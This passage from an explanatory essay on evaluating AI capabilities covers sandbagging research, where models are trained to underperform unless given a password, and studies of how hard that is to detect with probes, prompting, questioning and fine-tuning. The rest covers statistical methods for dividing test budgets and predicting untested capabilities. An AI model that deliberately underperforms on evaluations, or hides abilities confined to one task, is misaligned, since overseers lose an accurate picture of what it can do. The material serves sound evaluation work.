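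Unlocking often spread from one field to another. After training on examples from one branch of mathematics, the model recovered its ability in the others, even when Greenblatt and colleagues had given each branch a different password. Training on programming also helped with mathematics if the lock had covered both. But examples from a field the lock had not covered were not very effective.

Some locks are harder to open than others. In a small artificial task, models that had never learned to behave normally before being locked took two to four times as many examples to unlock. *The Elicitation Game* introduced a stronger lock based on circuit-breaking. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) explains that ordinary locking trains only the model's answers, while circuit-breaking also changes the internal representations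 behind them.

*The Elicitation Game* compared prompting, fine-tuning and *activation steering*, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts recovered the ability behind both kinds of lock, but steering did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability behind the stronger lock. Prompting can therefore look reliable to an evaluator who tries it only on multiple-choice questions. The results also suggested that combining techniques improves elicitation.

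Krasheninnikov concluded that the success of fine-tuning was slight evidence against sandbagging being a serious problem. But the locked models are an imperfect substitute for models that really sandbag. They follow a simple trained rule and hide an ability they had just practised. A model with its own reasons for failing might perform well during training and still underperform elsewhere, and these experiments can't show how likely that is. The experiments also cover only abilities that the researchers already knew how to bring out.

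### A few deliberate failures among many accidental ones

The auditing game by Taylor and colleagues comes closest to the situation of an evaluator with a long list of capabilities to test and limited time. One team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged unless they received a password, Cedar on many tasks and Oak only on hacking exercises. The other three were honest, although two of these had harmless habits meant to look suspicious.

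A second team then had 160 working hours to identify the sandbaggers. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and used *probes* to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. In a second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could also train the models.

The second team classified only one of the five models correctly in the first phase. It wrote that it would be confident releasing only Cedar, and it was more than 90% sure that each of the three honest models was sandbagging. One of the honest models was a copy of a small model that the team already trusted, padded to look larger. The team expected a large model to do better and mistook the model's ordinary mistakes for deliberate ones.

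Training gave much clearer evidence. After learning from a single correct example, Cedar performed better than it had with the password, and the team's estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. Training on one science question also raised Cedar's score on the hacking exercises by 17 points.

The same approach misled the team about Oak. The team ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking example, so it used examples from other tasks and saw no improvement in hacking. It then wrongly lowered its estimate of the probability that Oak was sandbagging on these exercises from 75% to 45%. A later test showed that one hacking example would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. These results fit Clymer's distinction, because training on other tasks revealed the widespread underperformance but missed the underperformance confined to one task.

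The size of an improvement doesn't show how much a model was hiding. The password raised Oak's hacking score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain must have had another cause. Some honest models improved too, in one case by 10 points on science questions. Treating every large improvement as proof of sandbagging will therefore raise false alarms. Evaluators who only need to know what the model can do can still use the higher score, whatever caused it. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for now, and advise developers to train on the tested task.

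Other ways of detecting sandbagging also worked less well when the sandbagging was confined to one task. The probes gave higher readings for Cedar on many tasks, but they showed no more deception when Oak was sandbagging than when it was not.

Asking the model isn't reliable either. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked several models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B, the ordinary model that Taylor and colleagues had turned into Cedar and Oak, falsely confessed on three of them. In one case it said it underperformed on hacking exercises when it had tools, which is what Oak did. A smaller Llama model falsely confessed on six questions, while three models from other families answered all 11 correctly.

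*Propensities Please* (2026) instead tests whether a model tends to sandbag at all, which doesn't require knowing its true ability. It gives the model data-analysis questions with and without a note describing them as part of a dangerous-capability evaluation. In the fictional scenario, a high score leads to retraining that weakens the model. If a model does well without the note and badly with it, it may be prone to sandbagging, and an evaluator should be suspicious of its other failures. Doing equally well both times doesn't rule out sandbagging, because the model might still underperform on a few tasks that matter more to it.

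The total number of failures is unlikely to expose a model like Oak. If the model in the invented list deliberately failed at five of its 200 capabilities, the expected number of misses after five runs at each would rise only from 66 to about 69, well within the ordinary variation of about 7 either way.

A few deliberate failures could therefore go unnoticed, although one game with two sandbagging models can't show how often this would happen. Both models came from the same original model, and only one team looked for them. The game was also unusually hard in one respect, because the people who made the models were trying to fool the evaluators.

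Training the model on an example of the task worked best in these experiments. Training on one example takes little computation, but a list of 2,000 capabilities would need at least 2,000 examples, and somebody has to write or check each one. If a model is better than any available expert at some task, nobody may be able to write a good enough example. Greenblatt and colleagues found that poor examples recovered only part of a hidden ability, however many they used.

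## How should a fixed budget be divided among capabilities?

If an evaluator spreads 10,000 runs equally over the invented list of 2,000 capabilities, each capability gets five runs, and the evaluator misses about 66 of the 200 that the model has. Dividing the same runs differently can cut the number missed by two thirds or nearly double it. The best division depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

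| Aim | Capabilities that should get more runs |
|---|---|
| An accurate average | Those whose results vary most from run to run, with fewer runs where each one is expensive |
| A correct verdict on each capability | Those with a solve rate close to the threshold for the verdict |
| Finding as many capabilities as possible | Those where the next run is most likely to bring a first success |
| Avoiding the costliest misses | The same, weighted by the harm a miss would do |

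### An accurate average

Suppose an evaluator only wants the model's average solve rate over a list of *N* capabilities. Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of a single result for capability *i*, which is √(*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)) for a pass-or-fail test. With *rᵢ* runs for each capability, the variance of the average is

(1/*N*²) Σ σᵢ²/*rᵢ*.

If a run costs *cᵢ*, the division that makes this variance smallest for a given total cost is

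*rᵢ* ∝ σᵢ/√*cᵢ*,

a standard result from survey statistics. A capability whose runs cost 16 times as much should get a quarter as many of them, which still means spending four times as much money on it.

The rule often improves little on equal shares. If half the capabilities had a solve rate of 50% and the other half 1%, the rule would give them about 8.3 and 1.7 runs each, instead of 5. This would lower the standard error by only 17%, and the evaluator would need rough estimates of the solve rates in advance.

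One run per capability is enough to estimate the average on the invented list well. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that further runs are still useful because they show how accurate the estimate is. Suppose an evaluator plans five runs per task, and all five would always agree. One run per task then gives exactly the right average. But the evaluator can't know this from those single runs, because tasks with mixed results could have produced the same data, so the confidence interval has to allow for both possibilities. Repeating a random sample of the tasks shows how often two runs disagree. If they rarely do, a narrower interval is justified.

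Cheng and colleagues tested this on recorded answers to 880 programming tasks, with five answers per task from each of 16 model configurations. For each configuration, their design used one answer to every task and a second answer to 220 of them. The baseline drew the same total, 1,100 answers, at random from all 4,400. The design's intervals were narrower on average than the baseline's for 15 of the 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

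The method needs a long list of tasks. In constructed data where repeated runs always agreed, repeating about 10% of the tasks gave an interval 31% wider than the baseline's when there were 128 tasks, but 34% narrower when there were 512. The method also did badly on longer tests, where its intervals were narrower in only 6 of 144 comparisons on agent attempts and 27 of 528 on sequences of up to 1,000 responses. For short questions, an evaluator with the invented list could make 2,000 first runs and 500 repeats, and use the other 7,500 runs for something else.

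### A correct verdict on each capability

An evaluator may instead need to decide, for every capability, whether the solve rate is above some threshold τ. Statisticians treat this as a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler with a limited number of coins must choose which machine to try next, using only the results so far. Here each capability is a machine and each run is a coin.

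Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, show that a nearly optimal division makes

*rᵢ* × (*pᵢ* − τ)²

the same for every capability. Halving the distance to the threshold therefore quadruples the number of runs. With a threshold of 10%, a capability with a solve rate of 15% needs 100 times as many runs as one with a solve rate of 60%.

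Nobody knows these distances beforehand, so the algorithm first runs every capability once. It then gives each further run to the capability with the smallest √*r* × |*p̂* − τ|, where *p̂* is the solve rate observed so far. Locatelli and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better at avoiding wrong verdicts, even one given the distances in advance. Each capability can also have its own threshold, so an evaluator could set a lower one for dangerous capabilities.

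On the invented list, a 10% threshold is halfway between the solve rates of the capabilities the model lacks (0%) and those it solves 20% of the time, so the best fixed division is equal shares. The algorithm itself would be risky with an average of only five runs per capability. If the model succeeds on its first run at a capability, the observed solve rate is 100%, 90 points above the threshold, and the algorithm wouldn't return to that capability until every capability with only failures had received 81 runs. The budget would run out before then, so the evaluator wouldn't learn whether the first success was luck. The evaluator should therefore set aside some runs to confirm successes.

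Locatelli and colleagues try to avoid any mistake, which is hopeless for 2,000 capabilities with five runs each. The algorithm in *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret* (Tao, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) minimises the expected number of wrong verdicts. This suits a long list better, because an evaluator can leave a few borderline cases unsettled if the same runs would settle more cases elsewhere.

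*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies similar ideas to language models to estimate how many items in a benchmark have a pass rate above a threshold. For each item, the method calculates the probability *q* that the pass rate is below the threshold, given the results so far. The uncertainty about the total count is Σ *q*(1 − *q*), and the method gives the next run to the item where one more result should reduce this sum the most.

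Compared with cycling through the items in order, the method needed 43% to 44% fewer runs to reach the same accuracy on two sets of agent tasks, one with 15 items and one with 27. On 80 prompts for comparing two models' answers, it needed fewer than half as many runs. But on 100 harmful requests, with a threshold of 95% for the refusal rate, it saved almost no runs.

This exception matters for long lists of capabilities. The model refused most of the harmful requests more than 95% of the time. If all refusal rates start out equally plausible, it takes 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a rate is above 95%. So nearly every item needed many runs, and there were few easy items to take runs from. With thresholds of 80% or lower, where 13 refusals in a row are enough, the method saved 54% to 84% of the runs.

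When the model lacks most of the capabilities on a list, 10,000 runs are also too few to confirm that they are absent, however the runs are divided. It takes 58 failures in a row to be 95% sure that a solve rate is below 5%, which comes to more than 104,000 runs for the 1,800 capabilities the model lacks.

### Finding as many capabilities as possible

An evaluator who wants to find as many capabilities as possible mainly needs one success for each, plus whatever confirms it. If capability *i* is present with probability πᵢ, adding one run to a plan that already gives it *r* runs increases the expected number of discoveries by

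πᵢ × *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ʳ.

The best plan is to keep adding runs where this gain is largest, or largest per dollar if runs differ in price. For a given *r*, the gain is largest at a solve rate of 1/(*r* + 1), because the model has probably solved an easy task already and will probably fail a very hard one again. Bae (2026) likewise notes in *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?* that when the outcome is pass or fail, one more attempt is worth most at intermediate difficulty.

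An evaluator can apply part of this rule without knowing any solve rates, by stopping attempts at a task once one succeeds. Zuo and Zhu (2025) did this for mathematics and programming questions in *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute*. Their basic method keeps giving every unsolved question another attempt until the budget runs out. They compared it with dividing the budget equally and with a two-stage plan, which spends part of the budget equally to estimate difficulty and divides the rest accordingly.

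With an average of eight attempts per question, the method raised the percentage of 500 mathematics questions that Llama-3.1-8B solved at least once by 11.1 points compared with dividing attempts equally. Matching this result with an equal division would have taken almost four times as many attempts. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which solved most of the questions anyway, gained only 2.4 points. The method also did better than the two-stage plan.

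Zuo and Zhu also derive how much smaller a budget their method needs than equal division does. To solve every question with high probability, their method needs roughly Σ 1/*pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the solve rate on question *i*. Equal division needs roughly the number of questions times the largest 1/*pᵢ*. Both estimates ignore logarithmic factors. With 90 questions at a solve rate of 50% and ten at 1%, the formulas give 1,180 for their method and 10,000 for equal division.

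This result assumes that the model can solve every question. The basic method did poorly on a set of very hard questions because many were ones the model couldn't solve, and these kept using up attempts. The problem is worse on the invented list, where 1,800 capabilities never really succeed. Dropping capabilities after their first success would save only about 330 of the 10,000 runs, which would find about two more capabilities.

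To do better, an evaluator has to tell which failed questions the model could still solve. Zuo and Zhu found that, among the hard questions, those the model couldn't solve often drew incomplete or badly formatted answers, while solvable ones drew a greater variety of proper answers. Giving more attempts to questions with varied answers worked much better than the basic method. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a small predictor to estimate the model's success rate on each question before the model answers. Dividing attempts according to these predictions consistently worked better than dividing them equally.

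### A good ranking and a useless one

Suppose the evaluator uses such signs, or expert judgment, to pick out 500 promising capabilities, and these include 180 of the 200 that the model has. The table shows how many capabilities the evaluator would miss under different divisions of the 10,000 runs. The last column assumes that the selection is no better than chance, so the favoured 500 include only 50 of the 200.

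| Runs each for the favoured 500 | Runs each for the other 1,500 | Misses with a good ranking | Misses with a useless ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 66 | 66 |
| 8 | 4 | 38 | 70 |
| 11 | 3 | 26 | 81 |
| 14 | 2 | 21 | 98 |
| 17 | 1 | 20 | 121 |
| 20 | 0 | 22 | 151 |

A moderate shift of runs towards the favoured quarter of the list gives most of the benefit. Going from 14 runs per capability in that quarter and 2 elsewhere to 17 and 1 finds one more capability if the ranking is good, but 23 fewer if it is useless. The 14-and-2 division finds more than equal shares as long as at least 105 of the 200 are in the favoured quarter.

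The evaluator can also check the ranking before relying on it. The 14-and-2 division gives every capability at least two runs, so the evaluator can make those 4,000 runs first. Leaving lucky successes aside, they should reveal about 72 capabilities. About 65 of these would be in the favoured group if the ranking is good, but only about 18 if it is useless. If it is useless, the evaluator can spread the remaining 6,000 runs equally and have the original 66 misses instead of 98.

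This is the main advantage of a low-effort first pass. On the invented list, the 4,000 results together provide a lot of evidence about a ranking, even though two failures provide very little about any one capability. In practice, the first-pass transcripts may also show which failures came close to success.

### Repairing the setup first

Sometimes the best use of runs is to improve the setup for every capability. Suppose the evaluator uses 2,000 runs to find and fix a fault in the shared scaffold, and this raises the solve rate of the 200 capabilities from 20% to 30%. Only four runs per capability remain, but the expected number of misses falls from 66 to 48. The repair lowers the expected number of misses as long as it raises the solve rate to just over 24%. If the evaluator also uses the good ranking to give ten runs to each favoured capability and two to each of the rest, the expected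 number of misses falls to about 15.

When there are several candidate configurations, such as combinations of model, prompt and sampling settings, the evaluator also has to find out which is best. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) develops a method for choosing among them. A configuration's *Gittins index* is the guaranteed score that would be just as good as paying for more tests of that configuration. The index is high when the configuration looks promising, its score is uncertain, or testing it is cheap. The method tests the configuration with the highest index next, and stops when that configuration has already been tested in full.

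Xie and colleagues chose among 103 to 152 configurations on three benchmarks of 805 to 1,000 examples each, and among 1,500 configurations on each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. After 1% to 2% of exhaustive testing, the recommended configuration was often almost as good as the best one, and the stopping rule usually ended testing at 1% to 10%. The method generally matched or beat simpler bandit methods at small budgets, but on MMLU subjects with few questions, methods that model similarities between configurations sometimes did slightly better. All the answers came from existing records, and Xie and colleagues used the same benchmarks to choose the setting that controls when testing stops.

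Comparing setups is harder when most tests fail. If the evaluator tries the old and the repaired scaffold on 1,000 capabilities each, the expected success rates are only 2% and 3%, because the model has a tenth of the capabilities. The standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points, so chance could easily hide the improvement. It is better to compare the scaffolds on capabilities the model has already shown. The rates would then be 20% and 30%, and 500 runs with each scaffold would give a clear answer. This comparison can still miss a repair that helps only with capabilities the model has not yet shown.

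### Avoiding the costliest misses

If some misses matter more than others, the evaluator can give capability *i* a weight *Lᵢ* for the harm a miss would cause. The next run should then go where

*Lᵢ* × πᵢ × *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ʳ / *cᵢ*

is largest. Because each failure multiplies this value by 1 − *pᵢ*, a large weight has a surprisingly moderate effect. At a solve rate of 20%, a miss that would be 100 times as harmful justifies about 21 extra runs.

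Evaluators can therefore test a few dangerous capabilities much more thoroughly while missing only slightly more of the others. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 capabilities are dangerous and the model has two of them. Giving each of the 20 capabilities 25 runs instead of five reduces the chance of missing one that is present from 33% to 0.4%. Taking those 400 extra runs from the other 1,980 capabilities causes about three more misses among them.

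*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) tested a similar rule for finding serious failures. It used 824 recorded trials of GPT-4o as an airline's customer-service agent in 70 scenarios. Each scenario had an impact score from 1, for looking up information, to 5, for an action the agent can't undo. Every failed trial earned its scenario's score, and the aim was to get the highest total.

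Their main method uses *Thompson sampling*. For each scenario, it draws a random failure rate from the range that is plausible given the results so far and multiplies it by the impact score. It then runs the scenario with the highest product. Scenarios with few trials have a wide range of plausible rates, so the method still picks them sometimes. The full version also uses a description of each scenario, for example whether it involves a payment, to predict failures before the first trial. The table shows how many points each method collected out of those available within each budget, averaged over 30 repetitions.

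| Method | 50 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 24.9% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest failure rate so far | 66.5% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Highest impact × failure rate so far | 82.1% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling without descriptions | 81.8% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with descriptions | 86.1% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

At 50 trials, the simple rule of multiplying impact by the observed failure rate achieved most of the full method's improvement over equal shares. The rest of the method added four points. Equal shares did badly partly because they spent a third of the trials on 24 scenarios that never failed. The full method spent less than 3% of its trials on those scenarios.

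The gain in distinct discoveries was probably smaller than the table suggests, because the same scenario could earn points again each time it failed. A method could come close to the maximum at 50 trials by finding a few serious scenarios that nearly always fail and rerunning them. An evaluator learns much less from the tenth success on a task than from the first, and should count each capability only once. The results also cover only one model in one field. The division of runs also depends on the impact scores, so a dangerous capability with a low score would receive few runs.

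### When early results decide who gets more runs

Bad luck can mislead any method that responds to results. With the invented list, dropping every capability that failed its first two runs would discard 128 of the 200 that the model has. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury call a scenario with few trials and no observed failures "unexamined" and warn against treating it as safe. Reserving some runs for a random sample of the dropped capabilities would show how many the method dropped by mistake.

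Bad luck also distorts the estimated solve rates. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove that observed averages tend to be too low when better early results lead to more data. Suppose two capabilities both have a solve rate of 50%. Each gets one run, and a third run goes to whichever did better, or to the first capability if they tie. If the first fails and the second succeeds, which happens 25% of the time, the first gets no more runs and its estimate stays at 0%. If the first succeeds, it always gets another run, which on average lowers its estimate from 100% to 75%. Across all outcomes, its average estimate is 43.75%.

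Dropping capabilities after their first success causes the opposite error. If the true solve rate is 20%, the observed rate at the first success averages about 40%. An evaluator who combines the two approaches might not know whether the estimates are too high or too low.

An evaluator can avoid this problem by using the adaptive runs to find capabilities, then estimating their solve rates only from a fixed number of new runs. Nie and colleagues also propose a statistical correction that accounts for how the data was collected. The correction reduced bias and overall error in their experiments. Ordinary averages are good enough if the evaluator only needs to know whether a confirmed success occurred.

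Confidence intervals can fail for a related reason. A standard 95% interval assumes the evaluator fixed the number of runs in advance. An evaluator who recalculates the interval after every run, and stops as soon as it lies entirely above the threshold, is more likely to reach a wrong verdict because each recalculation is another opportunity for error.

An evaluator can avoid this problem by choosing which tasks to repeat before looking at any results, as Cheng and colleagues did in their main test. They warn that choosing repeats based on earlier results requires a separate proof. An evaluator who wants to look at the results along the way can use a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that are all correct at the same time with the stated probability. These intervals are usually wider. The probability distributions that Kher and colleagues use also remain valid when earlier results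 determine the next run, but they depend on the evaluator's initial assumptions about pass rates.

The upper bound on a solve rate is an exception when every attempt has failed. After 14 failures in a row, the bound of 19% holds however the evaluator decided when to stop, because a model with a higher solve rate would fail its first 14 attempts less than 5% of the time.

### Comparing models that received different runs

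An adaptive method may give two models different numbers of runs on the same capability. If both models have a solve rate of 20% and one gets 14 runs while the other gets two, the evaluator has a 96% chance of seeing at least one success from the first and a 36% chance from the second. Across a long list of capabilities, differences like this could make one model look much more capable than the other.

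Kher and colleagues avoid this by choosing runs for both models together. For each item, they add up the expected reduction in uncertainty for the two models, then run both models on the item with the largest total. In a simulation where each model had half as many runs as there were items, this identified the better model 84% of the time, compared with 73% for cycling through the items.

That solution requires testing both models at the same time. To compare a new model with one tested last year, an evaluator could give every model the same fixed number of runs on every capability and base the comparison only on those runs. On the invented list, these could be the two initial runs per capability, with the other 6,000 going wherever they are most useful for the new model.

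### When the first run is the expensive one

The five recent methods were all tested in settings where starting on a new item costs nothing extra. In the airline study, fees for the simulated customer came to less than seven cents for all 50 trials, excluding the agent's fees. Xie and colleagues used a fixed price per example for each configuration. For many dangerous capabilities, by contrast, someone has to build a task, check it and perhaps fine-tune the model before the first run.

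Suppose the evaluator's budget is still worth 10,000 runs, but preparing each capability on the invented list uses as much of it as three runs. Preparing all 2,000 capabilities then uses the equivalent of 6,000 runs. That leaves only two runs per capability, and the evaluator misses 128 of the 200. A first pass over the whole list can no longer be done with a small share of the budget, because most of what it uses goes to preparation, before there are any results.

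If the evaluator prepared only the 500 favoured capabilities and gave each of them 17 runs, there would be about 24 misses with a good ranking and about 151 with a useless one. This plan produces no results for the other 1,500 capabilities, so the evaluator would never learn that the ranking was wrong. As a check, the evaluator could also prepare a random sample of 100 of the 1,500 and give each 14 runs. The sample should reveal about one capability if the ranking is good and about ten if it is useless. Including preparation, the check would use as much of the budget as 1,700 runs.

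Waiting time limits adaptive methods too. If each run takes an hour and the evaluator waits for every result before choosing the next run, 10,000 runs take more than a year. Running many at once in rounds solves this, but the evaluator can then adjust the allocation only between rounds. In one of Zuo and Zhu's programming tests, giving each unsolved question up to eight attempts per round still beat equal shares, although the advantage shrank when the budget was small. For the invented list, eight attempts per capability would exceed the budget in the first round, which would need 16,000 runs. With one run per capability in each round, the evaluator could adjust the allocation four times before the budget ran out.

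## Can results on some capabilities stand in for results on others?

Preparing a separate test for every capability on a long list can use up most of the budget before the first run. An evaluator could save much of this cost by testing some capabilities and predicting the results for the rest.

Suppose the invented list of 2,000 capabilities consists of 100 groups of 20, and the model has either every capability in a group or none of them. The evaluator prepares one task from each group and runs it 20 times, for a total of 2,000 runs. If the model has the capabilities in a group, all 20 runs fail only 1.2% of the time, so the evaluator misses about two of the 200 capabilities the model has, on average. Testing each capability separately five times takes 10,000 runs and 20 times as many tasks, and misses 66 on average.

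Real abilities don't fall into such neat groups. How many results an evaluator can predict depends on how strongly abilities are correlated. The predictions also cover only the capabilities someone thought to list.

### Where long lists come from

People write some lists by hand. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which introduces a language model for mathematics and web search, includes a list of 183 capabilities in 18 categories. Each capability is narrow enough that a failure points to a specific weakness. Capabilities have about 14 questions each on average, with varied wording and three levels of difficulty.

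In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had a language model write the list instead. One model, the *scientist*, invents tasks for a *subject* model, which can be a copy of itself. The scientist is given a random sample of earlier tasks and proposes a new family of tasks, with instructions and a scoring method. It checks how easily the subject solves them and adjusts the difficulty. It then compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and discards it if it isn't interestingly new. The subject attempts each remaining task several times. Consistent success counts as a discovered capability and consistent failure as a discovered weakness.

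With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 proposals produced 1,330 new tasks, at about ten cents each. The tasks fell into 25 clusters, including puzzles, programming, creative writing and legal interpretation. Survey participants judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They also mostly agreed with the automatic scoring, which had an F1 score of 0.86. F1 is 1 if the scoring passes exactly the answers that people pass, and every wrong pass or wrong failure lowers it. Wrong passes were more common than wrong failures, so the method tends to overstate what a model can do. Agreement was lowest on very difficult tasks, where the participants may also have made mistakes.

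The list was far from complete. After 5,000 proposals, about one in five was still new. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 became the scientist, with GPT-4o still the subject, it found 2,873 tasks in 46 clusters, some of them unlike anything GPT-4o had proposed. Repeated runs with GPT-4o as the scientist gave similar lists, so an evaluator who used only GPT-4o as the scientist might have wrongly concluded that the list was complete. All the tasks were also short text exercises, very different from an hour-long attack on a network.

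In the system that produced 433 capabilities and 11,800 tasks for mathematics, a model divides the field into areas and capabilities, then writes, solves and checks tasks for each capability. The list covers 94% of the mathematical skills on Wikipedia. The system's developers solved 180 of the tasks by hand and found that 172 had correct solutions. The automatic check had accepted 158 of these and only one of the eight faulty ones. The tasks that passed the check therefore had far fewer faults than the programming benchmarks that OpenAI audited. However, many tasks for the same capability were nearly alike, so solving several of them was little more evidence of the capability than solving one. A list of dangerous capabilities would be harder to check for coverage, because there is probably no public catalogue of them as thorough as Wikipedia's coverage of mathematics.

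### Predicting from similar descriptions

The same system can predict a model's score on capabilities it hasn't tested. It places every capability on a two-dimensional map, with similar descriptions close together, and assumes that neighbours have similar scores. The statistical tool for this is a *Gaussian process*. It treats the scores as correlated random quantities, and a common choice for the correlation between two capabilities at distance *d* is

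exp(−*d*²/(2*l*²)),

where *l* sets how quickly similarity fades. Knowing one capability's exact score removes 37% of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about another at distance *l*, but less than 2% at distance 2*l*.

Choosing which capabilities to test on this basis is a form of *active learning*. One rule is to always test the capability with the most uncertain score. Another is to test the one whose result should most reduce average uncertainty over the whole map. A trial with the model o3-mini used 78 capabilities, half of which were set aside to check the predictions. Both rules reduced the error at a similar pace, but the second reduced uncertainty faster. The system's root-mean-square error came within 0.01 of that of exhaustive evaluation after testing fewer than half of the capabilities.

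An error of 0.01 is an average over the whole list, so the errors on a few capabilities can be much larger. Suppose a forecast for the invented list is exactly right about 1,995 capabilities but predicts a solve rate of zero for five that the model solves 20% of the time. Its root-mean-square error is also 0.01.

### Item response theory

Another way to predict results uses the answers of earlier models. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for testing people, gives each test-taker an *ability* θ and each question a *difficulty* δ and a *discrimination* α. The probability of a correct answer is

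P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − δ))).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The question's discrimination, α, measures how sharply that chance changes with ability. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time and a model one unit below it 27%. If α is 3, they succeed 95% and 5% of the time, so the question separates the two models much better.

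The evaluator first estimates every question's difficulty and discrimination from the answers of many earlier models. A new model then answers a few of the questions. The evaluator estimates the model's ability from those answers and uses the formula to predict its results on the rest.

The best next question is the one that should say most about the ability. Its *Fisher information* is

α² × P(correct) × (1 − P(correct)),

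which is largest when the model has a 50% chance of success. With α = 1, such a question contributes 0.25, while a question the model would answer correctly 95% of the time contributes only about 0.05. Information adds up over questions, and the variance of an unbiased ability estimate is at least 1 divided by the total. Sixteen questions at 0.25 each therefore bring the standard error down to about 0.5 at best. Doubling the discrimination would halve it.

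An *adaptive test* re-estimates the model's ability after every answer and then picks the most informative question left. A correct answer usually leads to a harder question. Bandit methods also use early results to choose later runs, but in an adaptive test each answer changes the forecast for every question, including those on other capabilities.

### Predicting 112 tasks from 16 questions

A single ability score can't describe a model that is good at programming and bad at law. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, gave each model a general ability θ₀ and three more specific ones. The formula becomes

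P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ₀ + *k*₁θ₁ + *k*₂θ₂ + *k*₃θ₃ − δ))),

where *k*₁, *k*₂ and *k*₃ show how much the question depends on each specific ability.

The researchers collected 65 models' answers to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. In each of 20 trials, they fitted the formula to 55 models and treated the other ten as new. The new models answered selected questions from some tasks, and the formula predicted their scores on tasks they had not attempted. At each step, the method chose the question expected to reduce the uncertainty of those predictions the most.

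After 16 questions, the predicted scores on 112 unseen tasks were off by less than 7 percentage points on average. After 128 questions, the error was about 5 to 6 points, so eight times as many questions improved the predictions only slightly. Part of the remaining error is unavoidable, because each task's measured score came from a sample of 128 questions. If a task's true score is 50%, the score on such a sample will differ from it by about 3.5 points on average, by chance alone. Much of the rest presumably comes from features specific to each task, which questions from other tasks can't measure.

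Some questions used 60 times as many tokens as others, so Krumdick and colleagues also divided each question's expected benefit by the number of tokens it usually used. This cut the tokens needed to reach an error of 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000. Random selection needed almost 400,000. Picking the questions that used the fewest tokens did not work well, because many of them provide little information about a model's abilities.

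The main analysis left out reasoning models, though a preliminary check suggested that the method works for them too. The dataset consists mostly of questions with short answers or small programs, so we can't assume that 16 such questions would predict success at a long hacking task to within 7 points.

New capabilities pose a more basic difficulty. If every earlier model failed a question, the data show that it was too hard for all of them, but not whether the next model will just manage it or fall far short. Evaluators face this problem when they look for the first model with a dangerous capability.

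Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes a method that may help by scoring tasks and models on the same scales, such as reasoning and domain knowledge. An evaluator can then compare what a new task demands with what a model can do. According to *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a forum post, the resulting profiles don't depend on which models the evaluator has tested. The post contrasts this with factor analysis, which derives its dimensions from the test results and is valid only for the models and data used.

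### What a score has to mean before it can predict another

Every method so far assumes some account of how ability produces results. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should state that account. In their view, a score supports a conclusion about capability only when combined with a theory of what being capable means, and different theories can lead to different conclusions from the same answers.

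They describe several theories from research on human testing. The table adds what each one implies about untested capabilities.

| Theory | What capability is | What one result says about other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Classical test theory | The average score on a set of questions | Nothing beyond the average |
| Item response theory | A position on one or a few ability scales | Changes the forecast for every question on those scales |
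| Cognitive diagnostic model | A list of skills, each mastered or not | Changes the forecast for tasks that need the same skills |
| Bayesian network of skills | Skills that depend on one another | Also changes the forecast for tasks that need related skills |

Of these, a cognitive diagnostic model most closely matches a long list of capabilities. It gives each task a *slip* probability, the chance of failing despite having the skills the task requires, and a *guess* probability, the chance of succeeding without them. On the invented list, the slip probability is 80%.

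The evaluator also has to decide whether a task needs all of its listed skills or only one of them. If it needs all of them, success is evidence for each skill, so a model that completes a whole network attack probably has the component skills. Failure doesn't show which skill is missing. If any one skill is enough, failure is evidence against all of them, and success doesn't show which one the model used. Højmark and colleagues found that models often skip the expected stages of a task, so assuming that every listed skill is necessary can credit a model with skills it doesn't have.

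Jo and Wilson tested how much the choice of theory matters, using seven open models on eight types of task with several wordings of each question. Average scores and item response theory ranked the open models similarly, but the skill models sometimes gave different results. The open models did poorly on movie recommendations, and in the simpler skill model only weak social reasoning could explain this. The network skill model also allowed for weak knowledge of the world, and it gave the open models much higher scores for social reasoning from the same answers. An evaluator who used these scores to predict whether a model could manipulate people could reach opposite conclusions depending on the skill model.

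All these theories also treat a test-taker's unexplained mistakes as random, but language models make systematic mistakes that depend on the wording, the settings and the earlier conversation. If the same people write all the questions, with only one wording for each, their style can shift many scores in the same direction, and the predictions will shift too.

Jo and Wilson propose an *Evaluation Card* on which evaluators report what a higher score means, how the tasks relate to one another and which sources of variation the test held fixed. Evaluators should also check whether another plausible theory leads to the same conclusion. This check matters most when results are predicted rather than measured, because there is no direct test to show that the theory is wrong.

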